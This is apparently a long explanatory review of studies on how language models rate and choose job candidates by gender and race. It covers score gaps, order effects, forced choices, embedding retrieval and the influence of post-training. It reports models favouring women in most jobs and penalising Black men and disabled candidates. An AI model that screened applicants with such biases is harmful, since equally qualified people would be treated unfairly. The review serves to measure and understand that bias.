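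A model can match human decisions on average but differ from them in particular jobs. Cruz and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with an earlier Mexican audit in which employers called back 12.1% of women and 9.9% of men when the CVs had no photographs. If employers had called the 11% of candidates with GPT-4o's highest scores, they would have called 12.3% of women and 9.7% of men. Cruz and colleagues also compared the scores with the choices of 124 Mexican students who ranked CVs for particular jobs. For a financial manager, only 22.6% of the students ranked a woman first, but women made up 56.5% of the top quarter of GPT-4o's scores. For a cleaning job, 58.9% of the students ranked a woman first, and women made up 52.0% of GPT-4o's top quarter. The students followed the stereotypes more closely than the model did, though students are not recruiters, and picking the best of four CVs is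 a different task from scoring thousands.

### Six fields compared

The next table compares the pattern in the PNAS study with results from particular fields. The figures in the second column are predictions, not measured results. They come from applying the same rough straight line as before to the share of women in each US occupation in 2025.

| Field | Predicted gap in score | Other evidence | Strength |
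|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | +2.0% | Favours women in Texas (eleven models, 2024) and Mexico (GPT-4o) | Fairly strong |
| Healthcare | +2.5% for nurses | Favours women among Mexican nurses (GPT-4o) | Moderate for nurses, very thin for other jobs |
| Human resources | +2.0% | Llama 3.1 chose women more often when jobs required recruitment skills | Thin |
| Sales | About 0 | Llama 3.1 chose men more often when jobs required sales and management skills | Thin |
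| IT | −1.7% for developers | Favours women among Mexican developers (GPT-4o); Llama 3.1 chose men more often for technical jobs | Conflicting |
| Engineering | −2.3% for mechanical engineers | No large separate test | Very thin |

Teaching has the best evidence because two experiments with very different designs agree, one using real applications and the other using CVs assembled from lists. However, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that found no gender bias in teaching, construction or IT.

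The healthcare result comes from one model and one occupation. It provides little evidence about surgeons, most of whom are men, and for whom the pattern would predict a gap in the opposite direction. In the test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o showed small gaps opposite to the pattern in both healthcare and engineering, but about ten résumés in each field are too few to conclude much from either gap.

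The pattern is most in doubt in IT. The headline of Antipov's article says that leading models underpay women in IT, but the article gives no separate result for IT workers. GPT-4o gave female developers a small advantage that is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3.1's choices favoured men, but it is a small model and was given no CVs. The two experiments differed in model, country and task, so it isn't possible to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

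Evidence on human resources and sales is thin, for both ratings and stereotypes. When Ullasci and colleagues asked GPT-5 to invent ideal candidates for a human resources job, it made every one a woman, but no large gender-swap experiment has reported how models score real applicants for such jobs. The PNAS researchers recommend auditing each occupation separately, which in sales would mean testing jobs such as cashier and wholesale representative one by one.

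## Which gender do models favour on average, and has this changed with newer models?

Most experiments that combine results from many jobs find that models rate women slightly higher than equally qualified men, though the average gap was close to zero in the study of 98 occupations. The gap differs a lot between models. In the one experiment that gave the same test to models released over three years, the gap was smaller in 2026 models than in 2024 ones. The newest OpenAI models that researchers have audited show no clear gap.

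### Women and Black men in 361,000 résumés

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés randomly recombined work histories, degrees and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Each had a name that suggested a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man.

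Each résumé appeared under only one name, so this was not a gender-swap experiment. With random assignment and about 90,000 résumés in each of the four groups, the groups' average qualifications could differ only very slightly by chance.

Women scored 0.45 points higher than men. For a candidate with a score of 75, that is a difference of 0.6%. The gap depended strongly on race:

| Group | Score compared with white men |
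|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

Among white candidates, women scored 0.22 points higher than men. Among Black candidates the gap was 0.68 points, about three times as large. Black candidates averaged only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black men scored lower than white men while Black women scored higher than white women. An audit that reported gender and race separately would have missed most of the penalty for Black men.

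When An and colleagues split the 20 jobs by their share of women workers, women scored higher in both halves. The advantage remained when they gave the model a full job advertisement instead of just a title, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. It was larger for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, though they call this result only suggestive because it rests on five states.

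An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for the version of their study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and that most scored Black men lower than white men.

### Japanese résumés

The preference for women also appears with Japanese résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) took 60 real American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They chose 12 pairs of first names whose final sound and written character strongly indicate gender, and gave every candidate the surname Sato. Five models scored the finance candidates for manager and secretary jobs, and the healthcare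 candidates for doctor and nurse jobs.

The female versions scored 0.162 points higher on average on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 95% interval from 0.121 to 0.203. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis allows some résumés to score higher than others overall but assumes that the gender gap is the same for all of them.

The researchers compared models using a standardised effect, d_z, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across pairs. For the five models together, d_z was 0.219 and the average gap was 0.162 points, which implies a standard deviation of 0.162/0.219 = 0.74 points. The results would be similar if, in 100 pairs, the woman scored one point higher in 37, the man scored one point higher in 21, and the other 42 were ties. The average gap would then be (37 − 21)/100 = 0.16 points, the standard deviation would be 0.74, and d_z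 would be about 0.21.

A high d_z can mean that the gap is large or that it is consistent. If the average gap stayed at 0.16 but the standard deviation fell to 0.2, d_z would rise to 0.8. Random variation between runs lowers d_z. In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the names with a placeholder, which made the two prompts in each pair identical. The scores still differed in 17% of pairs, even at a temperature of zero.

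For the same reason, d_z isn't comparable with the gaps in the Texas teaching study by Gaebler and colleagues, which reached about 0.2 standard deviations, measured against the spread of scores between candidates. In the Japanese experiment, candidates' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points, depending on the model, so the gap by this measure was only about 0.11 standard deviations.

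GPT-4o had the highest d_z (0.383), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.343), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.310) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.153). Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest (0.072), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

The gaps were smallest for nurses (0.171) and largest for secretaries (0.264), with finance managers (0.207) and doctors (0.220) in between, so they did not follow the usual stereotypes about jobs. The models also rated female candidates 0.141 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan.

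The original résumés came from JobFair, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues' summary, seven of the ten models in that study were biased against men in at least one of three industries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three, including construction, where men would have an advantage if the pattern from the 98 occupations held.

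### Hiring decisions and non-binary candidates

The paper by Gerszberg and colleagues, subtitled *When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager*, appeared in 2026 but comes from a 2024 master's thesis, so it tested models that developers have since replaced. The researchers asked about qualifications, hiring and pay in separate requests, so the answer to one question could not influence another.

Their main result, that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired, is a relative difference. If the models hired 50% of the men, they would hire about 57% of the women. The gap was much wider for hiring than for qualifications. This can happen if many candidates are close to the hiring threshold, where a small difference in the model's assessment can change its decision.

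The results behind the combined figure also differed between models. With ordinary names and the basic prompt, only two of the six models tested, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, made significantly different hiring decisions for women and men. The pay gap was small overall. Mistral had the widest gaps, but the difference was less than 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined.

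Non-binary candidates had no consistent advantage in pay, despite higher ratings for their qualifications. Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 offered them lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 offered them higher pay. The largest difference was in the smallest Llama 2, where the share of offers above the average for the résumé was almost 16 percentage points higher for men than for non-binary candidates.

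### Thirteen models over three years

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same test, so their results can show whether newer models differ from older ones. Comparing an old study with a new one can't show this, because the résumés and prompts usually differ too. The researchers selected 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs by searching the titles for words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". They gave the model the employer, job title, location and date, but no description of the work, then gave it one candidate's profile and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

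The researchers tested fourteen models for racial bias and reported gender results for all except Grok 4.1 Fast. The next table reverses the sign of their gender gaps, so a positive number means the model favours women.

| Model | Released | Candidates advanced (%) | Gender gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91 | −1.92 | −2.13 to −1.71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25 | +5.80 | +5.48 to +6.12 |
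| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 57 | +1.85 | +1.65 to +2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 35 | +0.84 | +0.52 to +1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 51 | +0.53 | +0.34 to +0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 45 | +0.03 | −0.22 to +0.29 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 45 | +0.68 | +0.43 to +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 46 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46 | +0.41 | +0.23 to +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49 | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.85 |
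| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 81 | −0.11 | −0.35 to +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53 | +0.18 | +0.03 to +0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65 | +0.67 | +0.43 to +0.91 |

The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025, and the table uses the later date.

Only GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured men. Of the other twelve models, ten favoured women and two showed no detectable gap, although Gemma's small gap in favour of women is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap changes direction between the first and second rows, and the claim that older models favoured men depends on a single model.

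The evidence for the later decline comes from more models. The average gap is +2.3 points for the four models from 2024, +0.8 for the four from 2025 and +0.3 for the four from 2026. Without Claude 3 Haiku, the 2024 average falls to +1.1. The gap for Anthropic's small models went from +5.80 to +0.41, and the gap for OpenAI's went from −1.92 to +1.85 and then to −0.11. But four models a year, from different developers, are too few to establish a steady trend.

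How much each gap matters also depends on the share of candidates the model advanced. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, so a woman's chances were about a quarter higher than a man's. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates, which left little room for a gap.

An average near zero can also hide many changed decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the man and woman different answers in 3,759 of the 48,048 pairs, or nearly 8%. It advanced only the woman in 1,886 of these pairs and only the man in 1,873. Some of these differences may come from particular names and others from opposite gender gaps in different jobs, but Gao and colleagues do not report gender results by occupation.

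The results also don't show why the gaps changed, because newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and post-training. The researchers suggest that post-training is responsible but did not test this. They mostly used the cheaper versions of commercial models and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning, so the developers' most capable models might behave differently.

The results on race don't show whether the penalty for Black men persists, because they combine men and women. Every model newer than GPT-3.5-turbo either favoured candidates with distinctively Black names or showed no clear gap, but the study by An and colleagues showed that such an average can hide differences between men and women.

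### The same model in different tests

Some of the models in this experiment also appear in other studies, where several gave different results.

| Model | Experiment | What the model was asked for | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | −1.92 percentage points |
| GPT-3.5 | An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | +0.45 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | +0.03 percentage points (not significant) |
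| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | d_z = +0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | +0.53 percentage points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | d_z = +0.07 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wen and colleagues (names) | Scores from 1 to 5 | −0.007 points (not significant) |

The disagreement over GPT-3.5 matters most because the reversal depends on it. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Armstrong and colleagues found almost no gap. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name, and Gao and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so version differences could explain part of the disagreement. The tests also used different jobs, profiles and questions.

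In the experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and the four newer models all favoured women, so the preference did not reverse in the newer models. The evidence that models once favoured men in hiring is therefore weak. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, shows little or no gender gap in any of the three tests.

### The newest models tested

The most recent models in any of these audits are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested both on 572 real CVs from 11 occupations, signalling gender with either a name or a line at the top of the CV. The models rated each CV on seven criteria, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

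| Model | Gap with stated gender | Gap with names | Typical variation between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.33 | +0.23 | 4.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.02 | +0.26 | 1.43 |

All four gaps favour women, but none is statistically significant. If GPT-6 Luna scored each version once, the variation between runs alone would produce a margin of error of about 0.5 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a gap as large as the 0.45 points that An and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

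Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two decision models, which choose among fixed answers without writing any text. JEV's scores varied by only 0.5 points between runs, and its gaps of +0.12 and +0.16 were significant. Laya always gave the same CV the same score. It showed no gap when the CV stated a gender, but a significant gap of −0.08 in favour of men when a name indicated gender. Because these models' scores vary so little between runs, researchers can detect gaps that GPT-6 Luna's random variation would hide, but gaps of this size are tiny even when they are statistically significant.

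Vohra and Ravikiran audited models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and likewise found no significant gender gaps after correcting for multiple tests. None of these newer audits included non-binary candidates.

The wording of a job advertisement can also change the direction of the gap, at least in small models. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six models with three to eight billion parameters how strongly they would recommend a job to a male or female candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores for women, while words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the wording, such as from regional director to patient care coordinator, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the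 effect of the job. The scores also measure how well a job suits a candidate, which is not quite the same as how good the candidate is.

### A small preference or none?

*Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of candidates affects a model's choice, describes earlier findings on gender as mixed and more recent ones as tending to favour women. The near-zero average in the PNAS study of 98 occupations conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the average preference for women among the 2026 models that Gao and colleagues tested was only a third of a percentage point. The PNAS study included recent models such as GPT-5.4, as well as Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, which shows little or no gap in other tests.

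The PNAS average also includes any difference in how well the models wrote résumés for women and men. If a model scored women 0.5% higher for identical résumés but wrote résumés for women that scored 0.5% lower, the average gap would be zero. The other experiments used identical résumés or assigned qualifications at random, so they would have shown the 0.5% preference for women.

The choice of jobs probably explains part of the difference too. Penalties for women in heavily male occupations lowered the PNAS average, and an audit of office assistants and coordinators would include few such jobs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues found that women scored higher in both halves of their 20 jobs, and the Japanese study found similar gaps for doctors and nurses.

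Most of the PNAS results come from prompts that stated the candidate's gender, whereas the large experiments that found a preference for women mainly used names to indicate gender. It isn't clear in which direction this difference shifts the average, since explicit pronouns increased the preference for women in the qualification ratings that Gerszberg and colleagues collected.

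## Do results change when candidates are compared instead of rated alone?

In the largest experiment to try both formats, models showed a clearer preference for women when they chose between a man and a woman than when they rated each candidate alone. The researcher David Rozado gave 22 models both tasks with the same CVs. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but their average scores for women and men differed by only 0.04 points out of 10. A model can give two candidates the same score, but it has to favor one when it is asked to choose between them.

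### How a forced choice breaks a tie

Suppose a model gives Emily and James 4 out of 5 every time it rates them, so the gender gap in ratings is zero. A researcher then asks the model 100 times which candidate is better, putting each name first 50 times, and the model picks Emily 57 times.

As in the choice between Mr. X and Ms. X, a preference too small to show in a score can still affect a direct comparison. Imagine that the model's assessment amounts to 4.02 for Emily and 4.00 for James, so that both round to 4. If random variation in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.11, Emily wins with probability

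Φ(0.02/0.11) ≈ 0.57

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A gap of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.55 would also give 57%. But if the standard deviation were only 0.011, the original gap of 0.02 would make Emily win 97% of the time. The percentage therefore depends on how large the preference is relative to the random variation, and nobody can convert it into rating points without knowing both.

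Separate ratings often tie, even on fine scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. In 7,000 pairs of answers, the separate scores tied 60% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie only 4% of the time. When the scores tied but a reference rating favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

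A forced choice can also exaggerate trivial differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners even when the scores of two sets of answers did not differ significantly, and that the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features to answers and found that these reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. A candidate's gender is also irrelevant to the quality of a CV, so one would expect it to matter more in comparisons. Random tie-breaking would give each gender half the choices, though, so a steady 57% requires some preference, however small.

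### Twenty-two models and seventy professions

Rozado released *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* in 2025 and published it in *PeerJ Computer Science* in 2026. The study tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, a model received two different CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the more suitable candidate. It then compared the same two CVs with the names swapped.

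Swapping the genders between the two CVs provides the balance that FAIRE's rankings may have lacked. A model that always chose the better CV, or always the first one listed, would choose the woman once and the man once in each pair. Women were chosen 56.9% of the time, so the woman must have won both times in more pairs than the man did. The difference equals about 14% of all pairs.

All 22 models favoured women, and the combined results favoured women in all 70 professions, though the preference was not statistically significant for carpenters. Models chose women more often in professions where women make up a larger share of US workers, with a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4o's scores in Mexico showed the same two patterns. Unlike in the study of 98 occupations, the preference did not reverse in male-dominated jobs.

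The published significance tests treat the women chosen and the men chosen as separate samples, although each choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man. This overstates the certainty of the results. The tests also ignore the paired design, which may have the opposite effect. Neither problem casts doubt on the overall result, which is based on 30,690 decisions, but each profession had only about 440, so results for single professions are less certain when they are close to 50%.

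Rozado also varied how the CVs identified the candidates:

| Change to the CVs | Result |
|---|---|
| Names only | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Names and a gender field | Women chosen 58.9% |
| Men labelled "Candidate A", women "Candidate B" | Candidate A chosen 52.3% |
| The same labels, alternated between men and women | No gender preference in any model |
| Pronouns after one candidate's name only | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% |

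The third row shows a slight gap in favor of men, even though the CVs no longer contained any sign of gender. The gap arose because twelve of the models chose "Candidate A" more often, and it disappeared once male and female candidates had each label equally often.

### The same CVs rated alone

In the 2025 version of *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, the models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, and men averaged 8.61 and women 8.65. Rozado reports that this difference was statistically significant across all models combined (t = 16.14), but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

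Those two statements are inconsistent. If 22 equally large groups have a combined t-statistic of 16.14, at least one group must have a t-statistic of 16.14/√22 = 3.4 or more, which would pass the correction. Perhaps the tests of individual models used the pairing differently. The small size of the gap is therefore better evidence of near parity than the lack of significance in single models.

The two formats also differ less than the 0.04-point rating gap and the 56.9% selection rate suggest. If the difference in score between two CVs for the same profession had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an employer who always chose the higher score, and tossed a coin for ties, would choose the woman about 52% of the time. The models chose her 57% of the time, so comparing candidates directly increased a small preference for women to a somewhat larger one.

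Scoring candidates individually does not always show a smaller gap than comparing them. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the study of hiring in Singapore, tested models in both formats on résumés that suggested gender through hobbies, activities and volunteering. When models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, male versions ranked above female versions in all four ethnic groups. When models compared résumés, male versions ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Indian and Malay ones.

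Two features of the design may explain this. The scoring test counted only résumés that reached the top score for their job, so losing one point could remove a candidate. The comparisons paired each résumé with a version that had no hobbies or activities, and never paired a man with a woman. The signals, which included a robotics club and baking, also changed the content of the résumés.

### The candidate listed first

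In Rozado's experiment, the order of the CVs mattered more than gender. Models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for the first position. Since each gender came first equally often, the two averages determine how often each was chosen in each position:

| Candidate | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70% | 43% |
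| Man | 57% | 30% |

Women listed second lost more often than they won, despite the overall preference for women, so an employer who always listed men first would have seen the models favour men.

*Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that the direction of the order effect depends on the candidates' quality. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compared résumés at four levels of quality for engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. The models tended to choose the first candidate when both résumés were strong and the second when both were weaker. With three résumés, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four levels. All three models responded more to order than to gender, and Claude 3 Haiku also strongly favoured certain names.

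Showing each pair in both orders keeps the order effect from being mistaken for a gender gap, but the effect can still hide one. In the earlier example, Emily scores 4.02 and James 4.00. If being listed first adds 0.05 to a score, then at a temperature of zero the model chooses Emily when she is first (4.07 against 4.00) and James when he is first (4.05 against 4.02). Each is chosen exactly half the time, so the choices don't show the small preference for Emily.

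At a higher temperature, random variation sometimes outweighs the advantage of being listed first, and over many runs the model chooses Emily slightly more often. Yin and colleagues used this method to look for preferences that the order effect had hidden. For one résumé pair where order decided the result at temperature 0, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other at temperature 1. Rozado drew temperatures at random between 0 and 1 where the model allowed it, so the order effect may have hidden part of the preference for women.

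*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead suggests that order effects arise when a model has no preference and chooses by position because the prompt does not allow a tie. The researchers predicted other choices more accurately when they averaged the two orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 splits. Order effects were also rarer in larger models. This explanation may hold for many pairs, but Yin and colleagues' results show that a choice that changes with the order does not prove that the model is indifferent.

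### Promotions and layoffs

If a model chooses women for jobs because it assesses them as better candidates, it should choose them less often for layoffs. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested this prediction for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen helped the person, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 where it hurt them, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

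| Decision | Women chosen |
|---|---|
| Favourable, gender stated | 56.4% |
| Favourable, names only | 54.1% |
| Unfavourable, gender stated | 48.7% |

The preference for women was significant in ten of the favourable situations. The two exceptions were medical decisions about who should receive an organ transplant and who should be treated first. Among the unfavourable situations, only relationship disputes showed a significant gap, and there the models blamed the man more often.

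If the models rated women higher and this affected favourable and unfavourable decisions equally, they would have chosen women for about 44% of the unfavourable outcomes. If they tended to name the woman whatever the question, the figure would again have been about 56%. The actual figure lies between the two, so both tendencies may have contributed, but the situations differ too much to separate them. The models also chose the first person listed in 57.2% of the favourable decisions, while the effect of order was weak or absent in the unfavourable ones.

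### Letting the model call a tie

An employer could avoid some arbitrary choices by letting the model mark two candidates as equal. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés that described the same qualifications in different words and included names, awards or memberships that suggested race and gender. The correct answer was to choose neither candidate.

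In the tests for software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between candidates 99% of the time, GPT-5 98%, GPT-4o-mini 72%, and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. When the researchers removed the option of a tie, models generally chose white men least often. GPT-5, however, chose all four groups at nearly equal rates, so forcing a choice does not always produce a gender gap.

A model allowed to call a tie may also do so when one candidate is better. When the résumés differed by a single relevant qualification, GPT-4o-mini picked the stronger candidate only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. Across all the unequal pairs, it chose neither candidate in 93% of its errors.

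### Matching résumés to job descriptions

An influential earlier experiment found a preference for men, but its models neither scored candidates nor answered questions about them. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a list of numbers, much as the older word embeddings did for single words. They measured how close each résumé was to a job description by cosine similarity:

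similarity = (r · d) / (|r| |d|)

Here r and d are the lists of numbers for the résumé and the job description. The result is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. In their later Brookings Institution article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) compare the process to a search engine, with the job description as the query and the résumés as the documents.

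Researchers added men's and women's names to 554 real résumés, used three language models to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. They tested each model in each occupation, for 27 tests in total. Men's names had a significant advantage in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's in three (11.1%), while the other ten showed no significant difference. Women's names had the advantage for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers, so the results did not follow the gender make-up of the occupations.

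The preference for men is less certain than those figures suggest, because it disappeared when Wilson and Caliskan compared names of the same race. Among white names, women's had the advantage in seven tests and men's in five. Among Black names, women's had it in 18 and men's in four. The combined and same-race tests can disagree because they took their top 10% from different pools, but the disagreement makes it hard to say that these models favoured men in general. The preference for white men over Black men was much clearer, with résumés bearing white men's names favoured in all 27 tests.

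A chat model asked for a score receives instructions and can apply a rubric, and its post-training may affect how it responds to gender. An embedding model of this kind only measures similarity. Because the name is part of the text, it can raise or lower a résumé's similarity to the job description without any judgement of the candidate. Similarities have many decimal places, so ties are rare and a tiny shift can decide who reaches the top 10%. On average, résumés from the right occupation were only 0.044 more similar to a job description than résumés from the wrong one.

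### Where each format fits in hiring

Embedding similarity most resembles the first search, when an employer narrows a large pool to a manageable number of relevant résumés. Direct scoring resembles the next step, when a screener rates each remaining applicant on the same criteria and keeps those above a cut-off. Pairwise choice is closest to the final selection, because finalists usually have similar qualifications, as Rozado points out, and so did his paired CVs. His 56.9% result is therefore weak evidence about how a model would score a few hundred varied applicants.

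Full pairwise comparison is also less practical early in hiring because it takes so many requests. Scoring 200 applicants once takes 200 requests, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 39,800. Sorting methods can skip most pairs, and Castleman and colleagues suggest using them to build a ranking, provided the model's choices don't contradict one another. With five finalists, an employer can compare every pair in both orders with 20 requests.

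## Why does a model's rating respond to gender?

Most of the general preference for women seems to come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after this stage. When candidates were equally qualified, the models picked the woman about 50.6% of the time before post-training and 53.2% after. It is less clear which part of post-training causes the shift, or why the gap between women and men varies by occupation.

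### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is that models learn stereotypes from text. A model that has learned to associate women with nursing and men with engineering will rate women higher as nurses and men higher as engineers. Another explanation is that developers train models not to disparage women or minorities, and this training overcorrects. A model might then rate women slightly higher in every job.

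The two can be combined in the straight line used earlier, gap = a + b × (s − 0.5), where s is the share of women in the occupation. Learned associations supply the slope b, and post-training supplies the general shift a. Suppose b is 0.25 and a is 0.06 on a five-point scale:

| Occupation | Women as % of workers | Associations only | Post-training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | 10 | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
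| Evenly mixed job | 50 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Nurse | 90 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.16 |

When both effects are present, the gap changes sign at s = 0.5 − a/b, which here is 26% women rather than 50%. GPT-4o's scores in Mexico show a pattern similar to the last column.

That pattern doesn't prove the explanation, however. A model could also learn a general preference for women from text that describes working women favourably, and post-training could flatten the slope by weakening the stereotypes. Researchers need to test the same model before and after post-training to separate these possibilities.

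### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine that had only learned from text. For each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the skills, education and experience the job requires. They made eight versions of every résumé, each with a block of text stating the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability.

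Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. A regression estimated how much gender changed the odds of being chosen after accounting for those qualifications. All 20 post-trained models favoured women. On average, they chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, a split of about 53 to 47. The researchers compare this advantage to a year of additional education, but in the same regression it equals less than three months of work experience, because the models gave experience much more weight than education.

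The human benchmark comes from a review of 169 experiments in which employers replied to fictitious applications. Women received 4% more positive responses than men, so the models' preference was about three times as large. The comparison is loose, since an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one.

### More decisive, or more favourable to women?

The paper's headline figure is that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%. The advantage was very small to begin with, so this increase amounts to about 2.5 percentage points in the share of choices that went to women.

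Much of the response to gender may also come from post-training making the models more sensitive to everything in the résumés. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random. Afterwards, the weight on gender was 5.0 times as large, and the weights on the five qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so gender gained only 10% to 48% relative to the qualifications. Being a woman was worth about 3.3 months of work experience before post-training and 3.8 months after it.

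Greater decisiveness can't fully explain the result, because if it did, post-training should also have made the occupational pattern about four times as steep, and it didn't. The next table converts the regression results into the percentage of choices that would go to the woman if both candidates had the same qualifications, in occupations with average pay and employment.

| | Occupation with the fewest women | Occupation with the most women |
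|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| After post-training | 52.7% | 53.6% |

Before post-training, the models had a slight gender preference that followed the gender make-up of occupations. Post-training raised the line relating this preference to gender make-up by more than two points, with no detectable effect on its slope. The two explanations together predict this pattern, though the slope is gentle and, across all 20 post-trained models, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

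Pay had a clearer effect. After post-training, the advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form. The advantage increased by a little under one percentage point for each standard deviation in wages.

These results also conflict with the study of 98 occupations, in which models scored women lower than men in the most male-dominated jobs. Here, the preference for women shrank in such jobs but did not reverse. The models in the earlier study had also written the résumés, which may explain some of the difference.

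### What in post-training could cause the shift?

Post-training covers far more than bias, and comparing a model before and after it measures only the combined effect. Post-training increased the advantage for women and Black candidates, but it also increased the penalty for disabled candidates, which is a reason not to assume that it simply teaches models to favour disadvantaged groups.

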